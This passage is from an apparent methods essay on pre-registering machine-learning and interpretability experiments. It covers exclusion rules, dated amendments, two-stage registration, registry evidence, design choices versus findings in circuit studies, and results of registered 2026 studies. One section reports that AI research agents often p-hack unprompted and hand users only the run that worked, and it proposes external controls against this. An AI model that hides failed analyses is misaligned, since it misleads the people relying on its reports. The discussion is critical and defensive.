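A plan should also commit researchers to reporting exclusions separately for each condition, because an exclusion rule fixed in advance can still change what is being compared. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty during step-by-step reasoning predicts whether its final answer is right. The plan excluded only problems where fewer than two reasoning steps yielded a readable answer. This removed just 262 of 7,275 records, but most of them came from one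 of the four models, which lost 14 per cent of its records on one benchmark. Another model lost none.

### Conclusions and changes of plan

Authors often leave out what they will conclude from each possible result. *Explanation Multiplicity* addressed this with two abstracts, drafted before the main experiment, one for each direction the result might take. The exercise is useful even if the drafts are never published. If both abstracts claim support for the same theory, the experiment doesn't test that theory.

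Anticipating every outcome is hard. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of why merged neural networks fail, began with a decision tree that had no branch for a stable reversal of the predicted effect. After the first main test, the researchers added a rule for reversals to the plan for their next experiments. They kept the first verdict reached under the old rules, along with the full text of every version of the plan.

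Changing a plan is legitimate, but it matters whether the author had already seen the relevant results. The deviation file for *Explanation Multiplicity* records this for every change, along with the date, and the researchers could add entries but not edit existing ones. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, the researchers added two experiments as dated amendments before running them and labelled the controls they added during revision as post hoc.

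The plan can specify some changes in advance. Vaccaro gives the example of a rule to switch to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90 per cent. The researcher can still adapt the experiment, but she can't decide afterwards which results should trigger a change.

The analysis code can also depart from the plan without anyone noticing. Cochran registered a correction for multiple tests and published the frozen analysis code before the main runs, but the code left the correction out. Cochran applied it later, found that no verdict changed, and reported the omission as a deviation. Running the script on made-up data before freezing it, and checking the output against the written plan, would be an easy way to catch this.

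### Registering in two stages

The researcher studying head 10.4 could write a detailed plan that named the head only because she had already explored the network. But writing the plan afterwards gave her the chance to choose whichever metric made the head look best.

Hofman and colleagues faced the same difficulty in predictive modelling, where researchers rarely know in advance which model will work. They propose registering twice. On the first form, completed before any training, the researcher states the research question, the outcome and the predictors, how she will construct the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics, and the simpler methods she will use for comparison. Before filling it in, she can check the data for missing values or odd codes, but she cannot look at how the predictors relate to the outcome.

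She then trains and compares as many models as she likes. She fills in the second form before she opens the test data. On it she records the chosen method and its settings, whether she has ever accessed the test data, what secondary analyses she plans, and what has changed since the first form.

For a circuit, the first form would fix the behaviour, the metric, the type of ablation and how to write the test sentences. After exploring, the researcher would use the second form to name the head and predict its effect. The registration for head 10.4 is in effect only the second form, so readers can judge only from her pilot history whether she chose the metric after comparing several.

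Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use the forms to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Before each 90-minute session, they gave the student a copy of the data with the outcome columns shuffled, so that the student could study each variable but not learn what predicted depression. Several students treated the first form as a list of things to try, and the researchers had to remind them to commit. One student later decided there was a better way to fill in missing values but kept to the registered one.

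At the end, the researchers asked the students what they would do if accuracy on the test data were lower than expected. Three said they would investigate but stick to the registered plan. The other three said they would change the model and score it again on the same test data, which would bias the result unless they reported it fully. Two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration as they went.

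These were six students from one department answering a hypothetical question, so we can't infer how common this is. But they had just spent over an hour hearing people explain why the plan had to come first, so filling in a form evidently doesn't guarantee that someone understands its purpose. Five of the six saw benefits in the protocol. One student worried that it would have ruled out earlier work on how transformers behave, then realised that the work had been exploratory and didn't need registering.

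### What proves that the plan came first?

In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the same study, Jessica Hullman concedes that registration is "still an honor system". Where researchers keep their plan partly determines how much readers must take on trust.

A public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted gives the best evidence of a plan's date, because a third party holds the dated copy. Researchers can usually keep the plan private until they publish, so they needn't worry about someone copying their idea.

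Many machine-learning researchers instead use a commit, a saved version of a project's files in the version-control system Git. Hofman and colleagues suggest this as a lightweight option. But Git takes the date from the author's own computer, which she can set to any date, and she can rewrite the project's history later. A commit is much better evidence if someone else recorded when it arrived or kept a copy. Cochran registered the plan on OSF and linked it to a tagged commit in a public repository.

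The registration also has to be committed separately from the results. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested whether safety monitors still work after the underlying model is updated. For two of its successful predictions, the registration, the score and the results all first appear in the same commit. The paper acknowledges that the repository therefore can't show whether the registration came first, although one of the two results files refers to a plan committed the day before.

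A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character gives a different hash, so an author can publish the hash of her plan, keep the plan private, and later prove that she hasn't changed it. The hash doesn't contain a date, so she has to post it somewhere that records one.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, report four registered studies of the prompts and code that surround a language model, the last of them registered on OSF. In that last study, they failed to commit one set of hashes before the first replication run, so they downgraded all of the study's results to descriptive.

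An internal note is the weakest evidence that a prediction was made before the experiment. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied why language models favour certain numbers when asked to pick one. They use "registered" for predictions they recorded internally before a run, and they state that there was no public registration. *LawKAN* (2026), a paper on a type of neural-network layer, reports 130 registered predictions, most of them from an internal experiment log. The released log includes 29 predictions that the experiments refuted, which is some reason to trust it. But readers can't check when the entries were written, and most will assume from the word "registered" that they can.

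### A date is not proof of ignorance

Even the best registry shows only when a document arrived, not what its author knew at the time. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, and Huang's whole analysis of it took only minutes. A dishonest researcher could run the test, register the prediction the next day, and then rerun the test as if for the first time, and every date would be genuine. An honest researcher might have tried something similar months earlier and half forgotten it.

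The registration date is much stronger evidence if the networks don't exist yet, because nobody can have examined them. Li and Sreedhar, for example, set aside a separate group of seeds for a blind replication. However, a small network takes little compute to train, so a sceptic could still suspect that someone trained it in secret before registering. The author could address this by taking the seeds from a public random number that comes out after the registration, such as a lottery draw. For a network that already exists, a colleague could write the test sentences after the author has registered.

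Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers who use language models to analyse data should register now and test on the next eligible model released. They tried this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they took to be none, and how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which was about half the time.

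They then looked for combinations of prompts and settings that gave a false result, meaning one at least three percentage points too high. For the first question, 17 of the 23 combinations that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next. For the second question, 32 of 44 did not. When they registered the test themselves in March 2026, 6 of 7 combinations did not give a false result on a model released six days later. The median wait for a new model over the period they studied was 10.3 days.

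Three points is a low bar with only 100 items. A model with no real preference would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31 per cent of the time. A lucky combination would therefore fail on a fresh, independent sample about 69 per cent of the time, close to the 73 per cent that Thomas and colleagues found for the diaries. The protocol seems to remove the advantage of having tuned the prompts, as intended, but it doesn't make a false result less likely than chance would.

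The idea is harder to apply to circuits. The next model won't have a head 10.4 that does the same job, so the plan would need a rule for finding the corresponding head. A claim about how GPT-2 small works also can't be tested this way, because there won't be a new GPT-2 small to test it on.

### A claim of registration that was false

Protzko and colleagues (2023), in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, reported that 86 per cent of their attempts to replicate new findings succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent in earlier projects. They attributed the higher rate to rigorous practices, including pre-registration.

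Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project had not set out to study replicability, and that its analyses of replicability had not been pre-registered, although the paper claimed they had. The journal retracted the paper after investigating for more than seven months, according to Hullman (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the researchers also selected outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data".

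The paper was about good research practice and had passed peer review at *Nature Human Behaviour*, so readers who saw the word "preregistration" had good reason not to check further. The only reliable check is to open the registration and look for the claim that the paper's title makes. For a circuit study, this means checking that both documents specify the same head, metric and threshold.

### When an AI agent runs the experiments

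Registration is harder to verify when experiments are cheap, but it is also more necessary. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". She replies that this is when researchers will keep trying until something works. In a simulation, she tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect.

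A timestamp proves little about a test that takes 30 seconds, because the researcher could have run it before registering. Vaccaro's main remedy, disclosing the pilot history, relies on the researcher's honesty. The template is still useful because it requires researchers to count the versions they tried, which even honest researchers may lose track of.

AI agents that carry out research make it harder to count how many analyses were tried. An agent can rerun an ablation with hundreds of prompts and settings overnight, then give its user the version that worked. The user might register that version without knowing about the others. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier findings that such systems often p-hack, searching for a significant result, without being told to. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that few agents check whether their experiments can test their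 hypotheses, and that independent checks for confounding factors are almost absent.

One response is to make the agent keep better records. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent logs each hypothesis, the tests it ran, the evidence and the resulting change in its beliefs. In trials on materials-science problems, agents worked through this cycle, and those built on more capable models used it more fully. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring AI scientists to register hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test.

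A log shows how many times an agent ran a test, if every run is recorded. It doesn't stop the agent from running the test first and writing the hypothesis afterwards, so software outside the agent's control has to enforce the order.

Such software also has to be switched on. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a script that would block building or publishing the manuscript unless a registration predated the final results. The script was never connected, so the study relies on Git timestamps alone. Both pilot experiments were run and judged within about 15 minutes on the same evening. Experiments that short would have left plenty of time for an unrecorded trial before the registration.

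A stronger arrangement would be for a separate service to hold the test sentences, or the seeds for new networks, and release them only after the agent has filed its plan. The service could also count the requests. If an agent asked for forty fresh test sets, its user could then see all forty registrations and how many had failed.

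## Which numbers are choices and which are findings?

A researcher who registers a plan chooses many of her numbers before she runs the experiment. Her paper reports them alongside the numbers she measured, often in the same table and to the same decimal place, so readers can easily mistake the chosen numbers for measured ones, or the reverse.

A design parameter is a number the researcher chose, such as the 77 sentences in the plan for head 10.4. A result by construction is a number that the design or the mathematics guarantees. For example, if the researcher replaces a head's output with its average, the output will equal that average no matter how the network works. An observed result is a measurement that could have come out differently under the same design, such as how far the model's preference for the right name falls after the replacement.

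The test for classifying a number is whether it could have come out differently once the researcher had settled the design. A design parameter is fixed by the plan and changes only if she changes the plan. A result by construction follows from the design, so she can work it out without running the experiment, and an untrained network would often give the same number. For an observed result, she should be able to name another possible value that would have counted against her claim.

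Only observed results are evidence about how the network works. Readers still need the design parameters to interpret those results, and results that are true by construction are useful for checking code, as in Huang's tests of the ablation.

### Circuits pruned to a target

Suppose a researcher removes connections from a network for as long as the remaining circuit retains at least 90 per cent of the full network's performance. If she then reports that the circuit retains 90 per cent of performance, she is reporting the threshold she chose. Her finding is how few connections the circuit needed, or how well it performs on prompts that the search didn't use.

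*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports both choices and findings. The method repeatedly prunes a language model's weakest connections and trains a small add-on to compensate. It keeps a cut only if accuracy on a validation set stays within five percentage points of the complete model's and general language ability stays within a similar limit. Senthil Kumar explains that all 96 final circuits therefore met the accuracy tolerance on the validation set. The method would have returned a valid circuit even if it had removed nothing, because the complete network passes trivially.

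Senthil Kumar then scored the circuits once on test prompts that the search hadn't used and found that 91 of the 96 stayed within the tolerance. The other five missed it by a median of 0.9 percentage points, and sampling noise on 1,000 prompts can easily be that large. Circuit size is also a finding. The condensed circuits had fewer connections than those from the strongest standard method in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, and more in the other two.

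ACDC, the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, works backwards from the network's output and tries removing each connection in turn. It judges each removal by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and equals zero when they are identical. If removing a connection raises the divergence between the circuit and the full network by less than a threshold, τ, the algorithm removes it for good. ACDC has no target for the circuit's total score.

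The researcher chooses the threshold τ. Each removal adds less than τ to the circuit's divergence on the search prompts, so the finished circuit's divergence must be less than τ times the number of removals. This bound holds by construction, but it is very weak. With τ at 0.01 and 32,000 removals, it guarantees only that the divergence is below 320. The circuit's actual divergence is therefore a finding, as is its size, though both depend on τ. On the task of completing a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand, which no choice of τ could have guaranteed.

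If a researcher tries several values of τ and keeps the one that gives a conveniently small circuit, the size is largely her choice. Conmy and colleagues avoided this on another task by running the search at many thresholds and plotting each circuit's size against its divergence on held-out prompts, so readers can see the whole trade-off.

The choice of faithfulness target can even reverse a conclusion. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained one copy of GPT-2 small further with ordinary training and another with adversarial training. In adversarial training, the model also had to predict text after an algorithm had altered its input to cause as much error as possible. Elimadi counted how many connections each version needed to complete names at five levels of faithfulness.

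| Faithfulness target | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80 per cent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85 per cent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 per cent | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95 per cent | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Reporting only the 70 per cent target would suggest that ordinary training gives a smaller circuit than adversarial training. At 95 per cent, however, the circuit from adversarial training is one eighth the size of the one from ordinary training. Elimadi reports all five targets but treats a circuit as faithful only if it reaches at least 85 per cent. This threshold excludes the 70 per cent target, the only one where ordinary training gave the smaller circuit.

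The round numbers also come from the design. Elimadi tested a fixed series of sizes, so an entry of 1,000 means the true size lies between the next smaller size tested and 1,000. Circuits with the same entry may therefore differ in size. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, looked for the smallest circuits that recovered at least 80 per cent of performance. It searched in steps of 10,000 connections, so it could not have found a circuit with fewer than 10,000.

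### Sparsity set in advance

The same confusion arises with sparse autoencoders, because in some designs the researcher sets how many features are active at a time. Elimadi trained autoencoders with 12,288 features on both versions of GPT-2 small and set them to use an average of 32 features per token. That average is not evidence that the model represents a typical token with 32 concepts.

The autoencoders' reconstruction error under that limit is a finding. The mean squared error was 1.129 for the adversarially trained model and 1.160 for the other, a 2.7 per cent reduction that was small but consistent across three autoencoders for each model. Elimadi also counted the different features active at the important words in the name-completion prompts, and found 1,196 for the adversarially trained model and 1,612 for the other. This count is also a finding, because the setting fixed only the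 average number of features per token, not how many different ones appeared across many prompts.

Other autoencoders penalise activity instead of fixing the number of active features. The researcher then measures the resulting sparsity, but if she adjusts the penalty until she gets the sparsity she wanted, the sparsity is again her choice.

When researchers build a known mechanism into a network to test a method, the mechanism is also a design choice, and the finding is whether the method recovers it.

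### Four bars for a network that reads brackets

McCann (2026, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*) trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to read strings of brackets. At each position, the network outputs the current symbol, the number of brackets still open, and whether the string is valid so far. McCann wanted a complete specification of how the network does this, and set four numerical tests, or "bars", for judging that specification. In a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the thresholds were in place before there were any results.

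| Bar | What it compares | Threshold | First network | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Divergence between the specification's predictions and the network's | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Observed |
| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference between their weights, after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | By construction |
| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | By construction |
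| Predictive | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of ablating a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | By construction |

These results look like three passes and a near-miss, but none of the passes is evidence that the specification is right.

The specification met the parametric bar because of a change of plan. McCann had intended to write the specification as a program and compile it into a network. But the compiler wasn't available offline, and a compiled program would have contained whatever its author wrote, whether or not the trained network worked that way. McCann instead used the trained network itself as the specification, after folding one kind of operation into the neighbouring weights and labelling what each part does. The test therefore compared the network's weights with themselves, and the difference was zero. The labels, which carry the explanation, aren't used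 in the calculation, so the specification would have met the bar even if every label had been wrong.

### Why the causal prediction had to succeed

The results cleared the causal and predictive bars for a less obvious reason. Suppose a component's unmodified output is *a* and its average output is *m*. Let *L*(*z*) be the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, when the component outputs *z*. The measured effect is the change in loss when the component's output is replaced with its average, *L*(*m*) − *L*(*a*).

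McCann had planned to predict this effect with attribution patching, which takes the slope of *L* at the normal output *a* and extrapolates in a straight line to *m*. The extrapolation is inaccurate if the slope changes between *a* and *m*. Across five networks trained from different seeds, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, so every network failed the causal bar.

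McCann then switched to integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for measuring how much each input contributes to a network's output. Instead of using the slope at one point, it averages the slope along the whole straight line from *m* to *a*. The prediction then has to match the measurement:

1. Let *g*(*t*) = *L*(*m* + *t*(*a* − *m*)). As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the component's output moves from its average to its normal value, so *g*(0) = *L*(*m*) and *g*(1) = *L*(*a*).
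2. By the chain rule, the slope of *g* at *t* is (*a* − *m*) · ∇*L*(*m* + *t*(*a* − *m*)). Integrated gradients adds up exactly these slopes.
3. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's slope between two points gives its total change. The sum is therefore *g*(1) − *g*(0) = *L*(*a*) − *L*(*m*).
4. This is the measured effect with its sign reversed.

Attribution patching and integrated gradients can give different answers for the same component. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If a component normally outputs 2 and its average is 0, replacing its output with the average changes the result by 1. Attribution patching predicts no change, because the slope at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope between 0 and 2, which is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying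 that average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer of 1.

The causal and predictive bars therefore each compared two ways of calculating the same number, so an untrained network would have passed too. The correlation of 0.9996 shows only that 32 points along the path were enough to approximate the average slope. When McCann repeated the calculation on Pythia-70m, a larger language model, the correlation was 0.98, which would have missed the bar, but only because of numerical error.

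Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and describe it as a "sanity check". It guarantees the total effect but not how a method divides it when several inputs change at once. For example, when the inputs to min(*x*₁, *x*₂) go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole change of 1 to *x*₁, while another standard method credits half to each input. Both methods give the right total by construction. The division depends partly on the path between the two points, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that even the mathematical arguments for preferring integrated gradients fix the path in advance. The question of how to divide the effect didn't affect McCann's test, which varied one component at a time.

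In the "Substantive?" column of the results table, McCann marks three of the four bars "no", and the text describes the causal and predictive passes as tautological. McCann deserves credit for explaining this, because few readers would have worked it out from a correlation of 0.9996.

The account of what changed is less careful. McCann calls a change to the training method the project's one deviation from the plan, but also discloses the new predictor, the replacement of the compiled program, and a cut in the sample for the behavioural bar from 100 million to 10 million.

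### The bars that could fail

The behavioural threshold was the only substantive test within a single network, and the first network missed it by a factor of 1.74. McCann kept the threshold and called the result a near-miss. The other four networks missed it by factors of 1.81 to 4.40.

Even this bar provides little evidence about the mechanism. It is defined as the divergence between the network and the specification, but the specification is the network, so it should also be zero. McCann explains elsewhere in the paper that the number measures the network's divergence from the correct answers. It shows that the network sometimes spreads its probability over neighbouring bracket depths when it should be certain of one, which could happen whether the description of the mechanism is right or wrong.

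The tests across networks were more informative. McCann had trained the other four networks from different seeds, with the first network's input and output weights copied and frozen. After aligning each one with the first, McCann used the effects of ablating the first network's components to predict the ablation effects in the others. The correlations were 0.69, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.52, all well below the threshold of 0.99. They could have been high, because no mathematical identity links the components of two different networks.

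The results for the predictive and causal bars are identical because McCann calculated them in the same way, as the paper acknowledges, so the four failures on each bar count as four in total. The weights also failed to match, differing by at least 0.26 against a threshold of 0.001. Yet three of the four networks passed the behavioural bar when McCann compared them with the first, because they gave almost the same answers even though their components didn't have the same effects.

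To explain this, McCann proposed that the networks compute the same function in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network was worse at reconstructing another's activations than guessing their average. After McCann fitted a rotation between the two networks, the autoencoder accounted for 97.6 to 99.0 per cent of the variation. The same correction recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variation across nine Pythia-70m networks.

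This hypothesis arose from the failed thresholds, and none of the four applies to it. The fitting method also guaranteed one of the results offered to support it. McCann reports that the fitted rotation is "exactly orthogonal", meaning it preserves lengths and angles, but the method considers only orthogonal matrices.

The recovery is a finding, but a less impressive one than the contrast with the uncorrected scores suggests. On the bracket networks, the autoencoders also accounted for 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A high score after rotation therefore doesn't by itself show that the two networks share the same features.

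### A ledger for the head claim

A researcher can avoid much of this confusion by listing her numbers. The list below is for the invented claim about head 10.4, and its results are also invented.

| Quantity | Kind | When fixed | Reasoning | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop among 144 heads in the pilot | Observed, but selected for being the largest | Not fixed | Used only to choose the head | 1.2 logits |
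| Smallest drop that supports the claim: 0.5 logits | Design parameter | At registration | Cuts the odds of the correct name by about 40 per cent; she would not call a weaker head important | None |
| Number of sentences: 77 | Design parameter | At registration | Gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true drop of 0.5 | None |
| Confidence level: 95 per cent, one-sided | Design parameter | At registration | Convention | None |
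| Sentences with a name longer than one token | By construction | At registration | The exclusion rule replaces them all | 0 |
| Change in the outputs of the layer's other heads | By construction, if the code works | At registration | The intervention comes before the layer mixes its heads | 0 |
| Sentences on which the intact model prefers the correct name | Observed | Not fixed; the gate is 70 | Checks that the model can do the task | 74 of 77 |
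| Mean drop on the new sentences | Observed | Not fixed | Tests the claim | 0.62 logits (limits 0.34 and 0.90) |
| Mean difference from the control head | Observed | Not fixed | Tests whether this head is special | 0.55 logits (lower limit 0.27) |
| Verdict | Follows from the rule and the measured drop | Rule fixed at registration | Passes only if the lower limit for the drop is above 0.5 | Unresolved |

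The researcher has shown that the head has an effect, but not that the effect is at least 0.5 logits. She might now be tempted to lower the threshold to 0.3, which would turn the result into a pass. The measured drop of 0.62 would still be a finding, but the pass would be her choice, because she would have picked the threshold knowing that the result cleared it. She could get a pass this way from almost any drop clearly above zero. To keep the ledger honest, she would have to record that she fixed the threshold after the run.

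McCann could have done the same with the behavioural threshold. Doubling it to 0.0002 would have turned two of the five misses into passes. A verdict can also change even if the threshold is fixed. The causal threshold stayed at 0.99, but changing the predictor turned five failures into five passes.

Setting a threshold in advance stops a researcher from fitting it to the result, but it doesn't justify the number chosen. McCann's reason for the behavioural threshold is that doubling the test set at that level should reveal no new disagreements. There is no comparable reason for requiring a correlation of 0.99 rather than 0.9 or 0.999.

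A correlation of 0.99 can be easy to reach when one component has a much larger effect than the rest. McCann's test used ten components, and ablating the most important attention head raised the loss by 23. If the effects of the other nine were spread evenly between 0 and 2, predicting 23 for the first component and 1 for each of the others would give a correlation of 0.996 with the true effects. These predictions would pass the threshold despite containing no information about how the nine components differ. Halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, so the threshold also doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size.

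A better threshold would follow from the claim. If the researcher claims that the specification describes every component, her plan could set a maximum error for each one. If she can't justify a single threshold, she can register several and commit to reporting the result at each. Readers could then see whether her conclusion depends on the threshold, as they can with Elimadi's five faithfulness targets.

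## What happened when predictions about circuits were registered?

Machine-learning researchers tried registration in 2020 and 2021, when workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted papers based on a question and an experimental plan, as journals do with registered reports. There was no third workshop in 2022, and the conference's main programme continued to review papers with their results included.

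The registered studies discussed below all date from 2026. They all make predictions about what happens inside a network, though not all of them look for circuits in the strict sense. They are preprints, a workshop paper and an online write-up. Most have a single author, and none comes from a large AI company. Several of the networks are tiny by current standards. Researchers who choose to register may be more careful than most, and nobody knows how many others registered a prediction, saw it fail and published nothing. These studies can therefore show whether registration is feasible, but not how often predictions about circuits come true.

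### Which kinds of prediction came true?

Li and Sreedhar studied models that learned and then lost the rule that "she" follows a girl's name. They published a verdict on each of 42 registered predictions. Twenty-two passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

Li and Sreedhar's models had 11.5 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-2 small. In one run on ordinary web text, the model correctly preferred "she" on 94 per cent of new test sentences by training step 925, but on almost none by step 3,500. Models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which the rule comes up far more often, kept it to the end of training. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a rule survives if the text supports it often enough, and that otherwise a more common pattern replaces it, in this case a general preference for "he".

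| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the amount of training data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which rules survive in which text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same rules in public models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| How often a rule must appear to survive | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The model's internal preference | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Weakening the pronoun rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring the pronoun rule | 3 | 3 | 2 |
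| Restoring it early or late in training | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weakening a second rule ("an" before a vowel) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Test sentences of a new kind | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Predictions about direction did best. The four predictions about which rules would survive in which text all passed, as did all three scoreable predictions about weakening the pronoun rule. Li and Sreedhar weakened that rule by changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in the stories. They then weakened a second rule by changing "an" to "a" before vowels. Accuracy fell at every step as they changed more of the text, from 96 per cent to 67, 49, 29, 13 and 0.

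For the pronoun rule, Li and Sreedhar compared the original text with three increasingly edited versions. The model's preference for "she" fell at each step. If editing had no effect and every order of the four results were equally likely, a perfect descending order would occur one time in 24. They acknowledge that this is modest evidence and put more weight on having registered the direction. The registered prediction was easier to meet than a perfect order, since it required only a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower, which 4 of the 24 possible orders satisfy. One of the edited versions also failed a validity gate, and the remaining three points would fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. The test with "an" is stronger because six points would fall in perfect order by chance only one time in 720.

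Other predictions that passed were unlikely to fail. Three were about the most extreme edits, which replaced every supporting example with a contrary one, so a model that has only seen "a" before a vowel can be expected to write "a". Two more were predictions that an attempt to restore the pronoun rule would fail, and they passed because no attempt succeeded.

One successful prediction is weak evidence about the mechanism because the way the measures were defined nearly guaranteed it. Li and Sreedhar predicted that the model's average preference for "she" over "he" would cross zero at about the time its accuracy collapsed. In both scoreable runs, the two events came within 100 training steps of each other. But a sentence counts as correct if the model gives "she" a higher probability than "he", so when the average preference turns negative, the model will usually be getting most sentences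 wrong. A few sentences with extreme values could have made the two measures diverge, but that would have been surprising.

Predictions about exact amounts and boundaries did worse. Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted that the pronoun rule would collapse further in smaller models of the public Pythia series, but their prediction of how far it would collapse in the smallest missed their criterion by 0.008. They also expected the "an" rule to survive when supporting and contrary examples were about equally common, with accuracy of at least 80 per cent in two of three runs. The runs ended at 76, 69 and 55 per cent.

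They had also registered a theory of how often a rule must appear in order to survive, and predicted from it that the rules with the most support relative to their competitors would end with the highest accuracy. The correlation between relative support and final accuracy was 0.8 in one setting but −0.5 in two others, with only three or four rules in each. Their other prediction from the theory, about which rules would have the least support, also failed. They could often predict the direction of an effect, but not its size or the point at which one outcome would replace another.

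The score of 22 out of 42 is a poor measure of the theory as a whole, because it gives a prediction that could hardly have failed the same weight as one whose failure might have refuted the theory. The score also depends on how the authors divided their claims, since two rows of the ledger each combine two numbered predictions. The list of failed predictions is more informative.

### What to do when a prediction fails

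Seven of the groups of predictions also had a falsifier, an outcome that Li and Sreedhar had agreed in advance would count against the group's main claim. Two of these falsifiers occurred. One came from a single training run on web text. They had predicted that every such run would end with accuracy below 50 per cent, and this one ended at 77 per cent.

The other falsifier led to the paper's most interesting result. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that they could restore the pronoun rule by adding supporting sentences to the web text. They tried up to three times the density of such sentences in TinyStories, where the rule survives, but the rule did not recover in any run. The paper's main claim, that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore, is therefore based partly on four failed predictions.

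They then thought the attempt might have failed because they had spread the extra sentences evenly through training, so about a third arrived after the rule had collapsed. After reading the first results but before starting any new runs, they wrote a dated amendment and moved all the extra sentences to before the collapse. None of the three new runs recovered either. One reached 100 per cent accuracy while the extra sentences lasted, then lost the rule once they stopped.

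This is a good way to respond to a failure. The researchers kept the original prediction on record as failed, made a separate prediction from the new explanation, and tested it with new runs. If they had written only that the timing was probably wrong, readers would not have known that better timing didn't help.

Neither the plan nor the amendment rules out another explanation for the result. Li and Sreedhar weakened the rule by editing text around the kind of names that appear in their tests, but they used other names when they tried to restore it, so that the model couldn't pass by memorising the new sentences. The model therefore had to generalise from one set of names to another to recover the rule, but not to lose it. This may explain some of the difference between destroying and restoring the rule.

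Another researcher working with small transformers in 2026 weakened a hypothesis after a failure. The original hypothesis was that a network keeps a piece of information in its activations only if it needs that information to predict the next token. The researcher committed two sets of predictions to a public repository, each before training the network it was about.

The first network learned to find its way through mazes. The next step depends on the current position and the goal but not on where the path began, so a probe should not have been able to recover the starting cell. The researcher allowed the probe's accuracy to be up to 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. It was 0.152 higher, at about 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one.

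The researcher then proposed that attention also copies inputs forward whether or not the network needs them, and called this "carry-through". Under this revised hypothesis, information given in the input should persist, but a quantity that the network would have to calculate and doesn't need should be absent. The researcher tested both predictions on the second network, which was trained on records of requests to a web server. The size category of the first request in a session was an input, and the probe recovered it with an advantage of 0.168, above the predicted minimum of 0.10. A running count of large responses had to be calculated, so the researcher predicted an advantage of no more than 0.10. The measured advantage was 0.29, or 0.22 after an unregistered correction for position in the session.

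The revised hypothesis led to two predictions about the web server, and one of them failed. The researcher dropped the half of the hypothesis that had failed and counted two successes out of two for the other half, carry-through. Only the web server result tests carry-through, because the researcher got the idea from the maze result, which therefore can't confirm it.

Revising a hypothesis after a failure is normal, and the public record made each step easy to see. But each revision made the hypothesis easier to satisfy. The original would have been wrong if a network kept any unnecessary information. After two revisions, the hypothesis predicts only that networks tend to keep their inputs, which is unsurprising because attention moves information between positions. The researcher also raised this objection, and estimated that the remaining claim had about a 40 per cent chance of surviving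 the next serious test.

A prediction can also fail in the opposite direction. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, studied the geometry of activations in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. If you carry an arrow round a small loop on a curved surface without turning it, it ends up pointing in a different direction from the one it started in. Holonomy measures this rotation, which is zero on a flat surface. Richards drew loops in planes defined by pairs of sparse-autoencoder features and predicted at least 25 per cent more holonomy when both features were active than when only one was.

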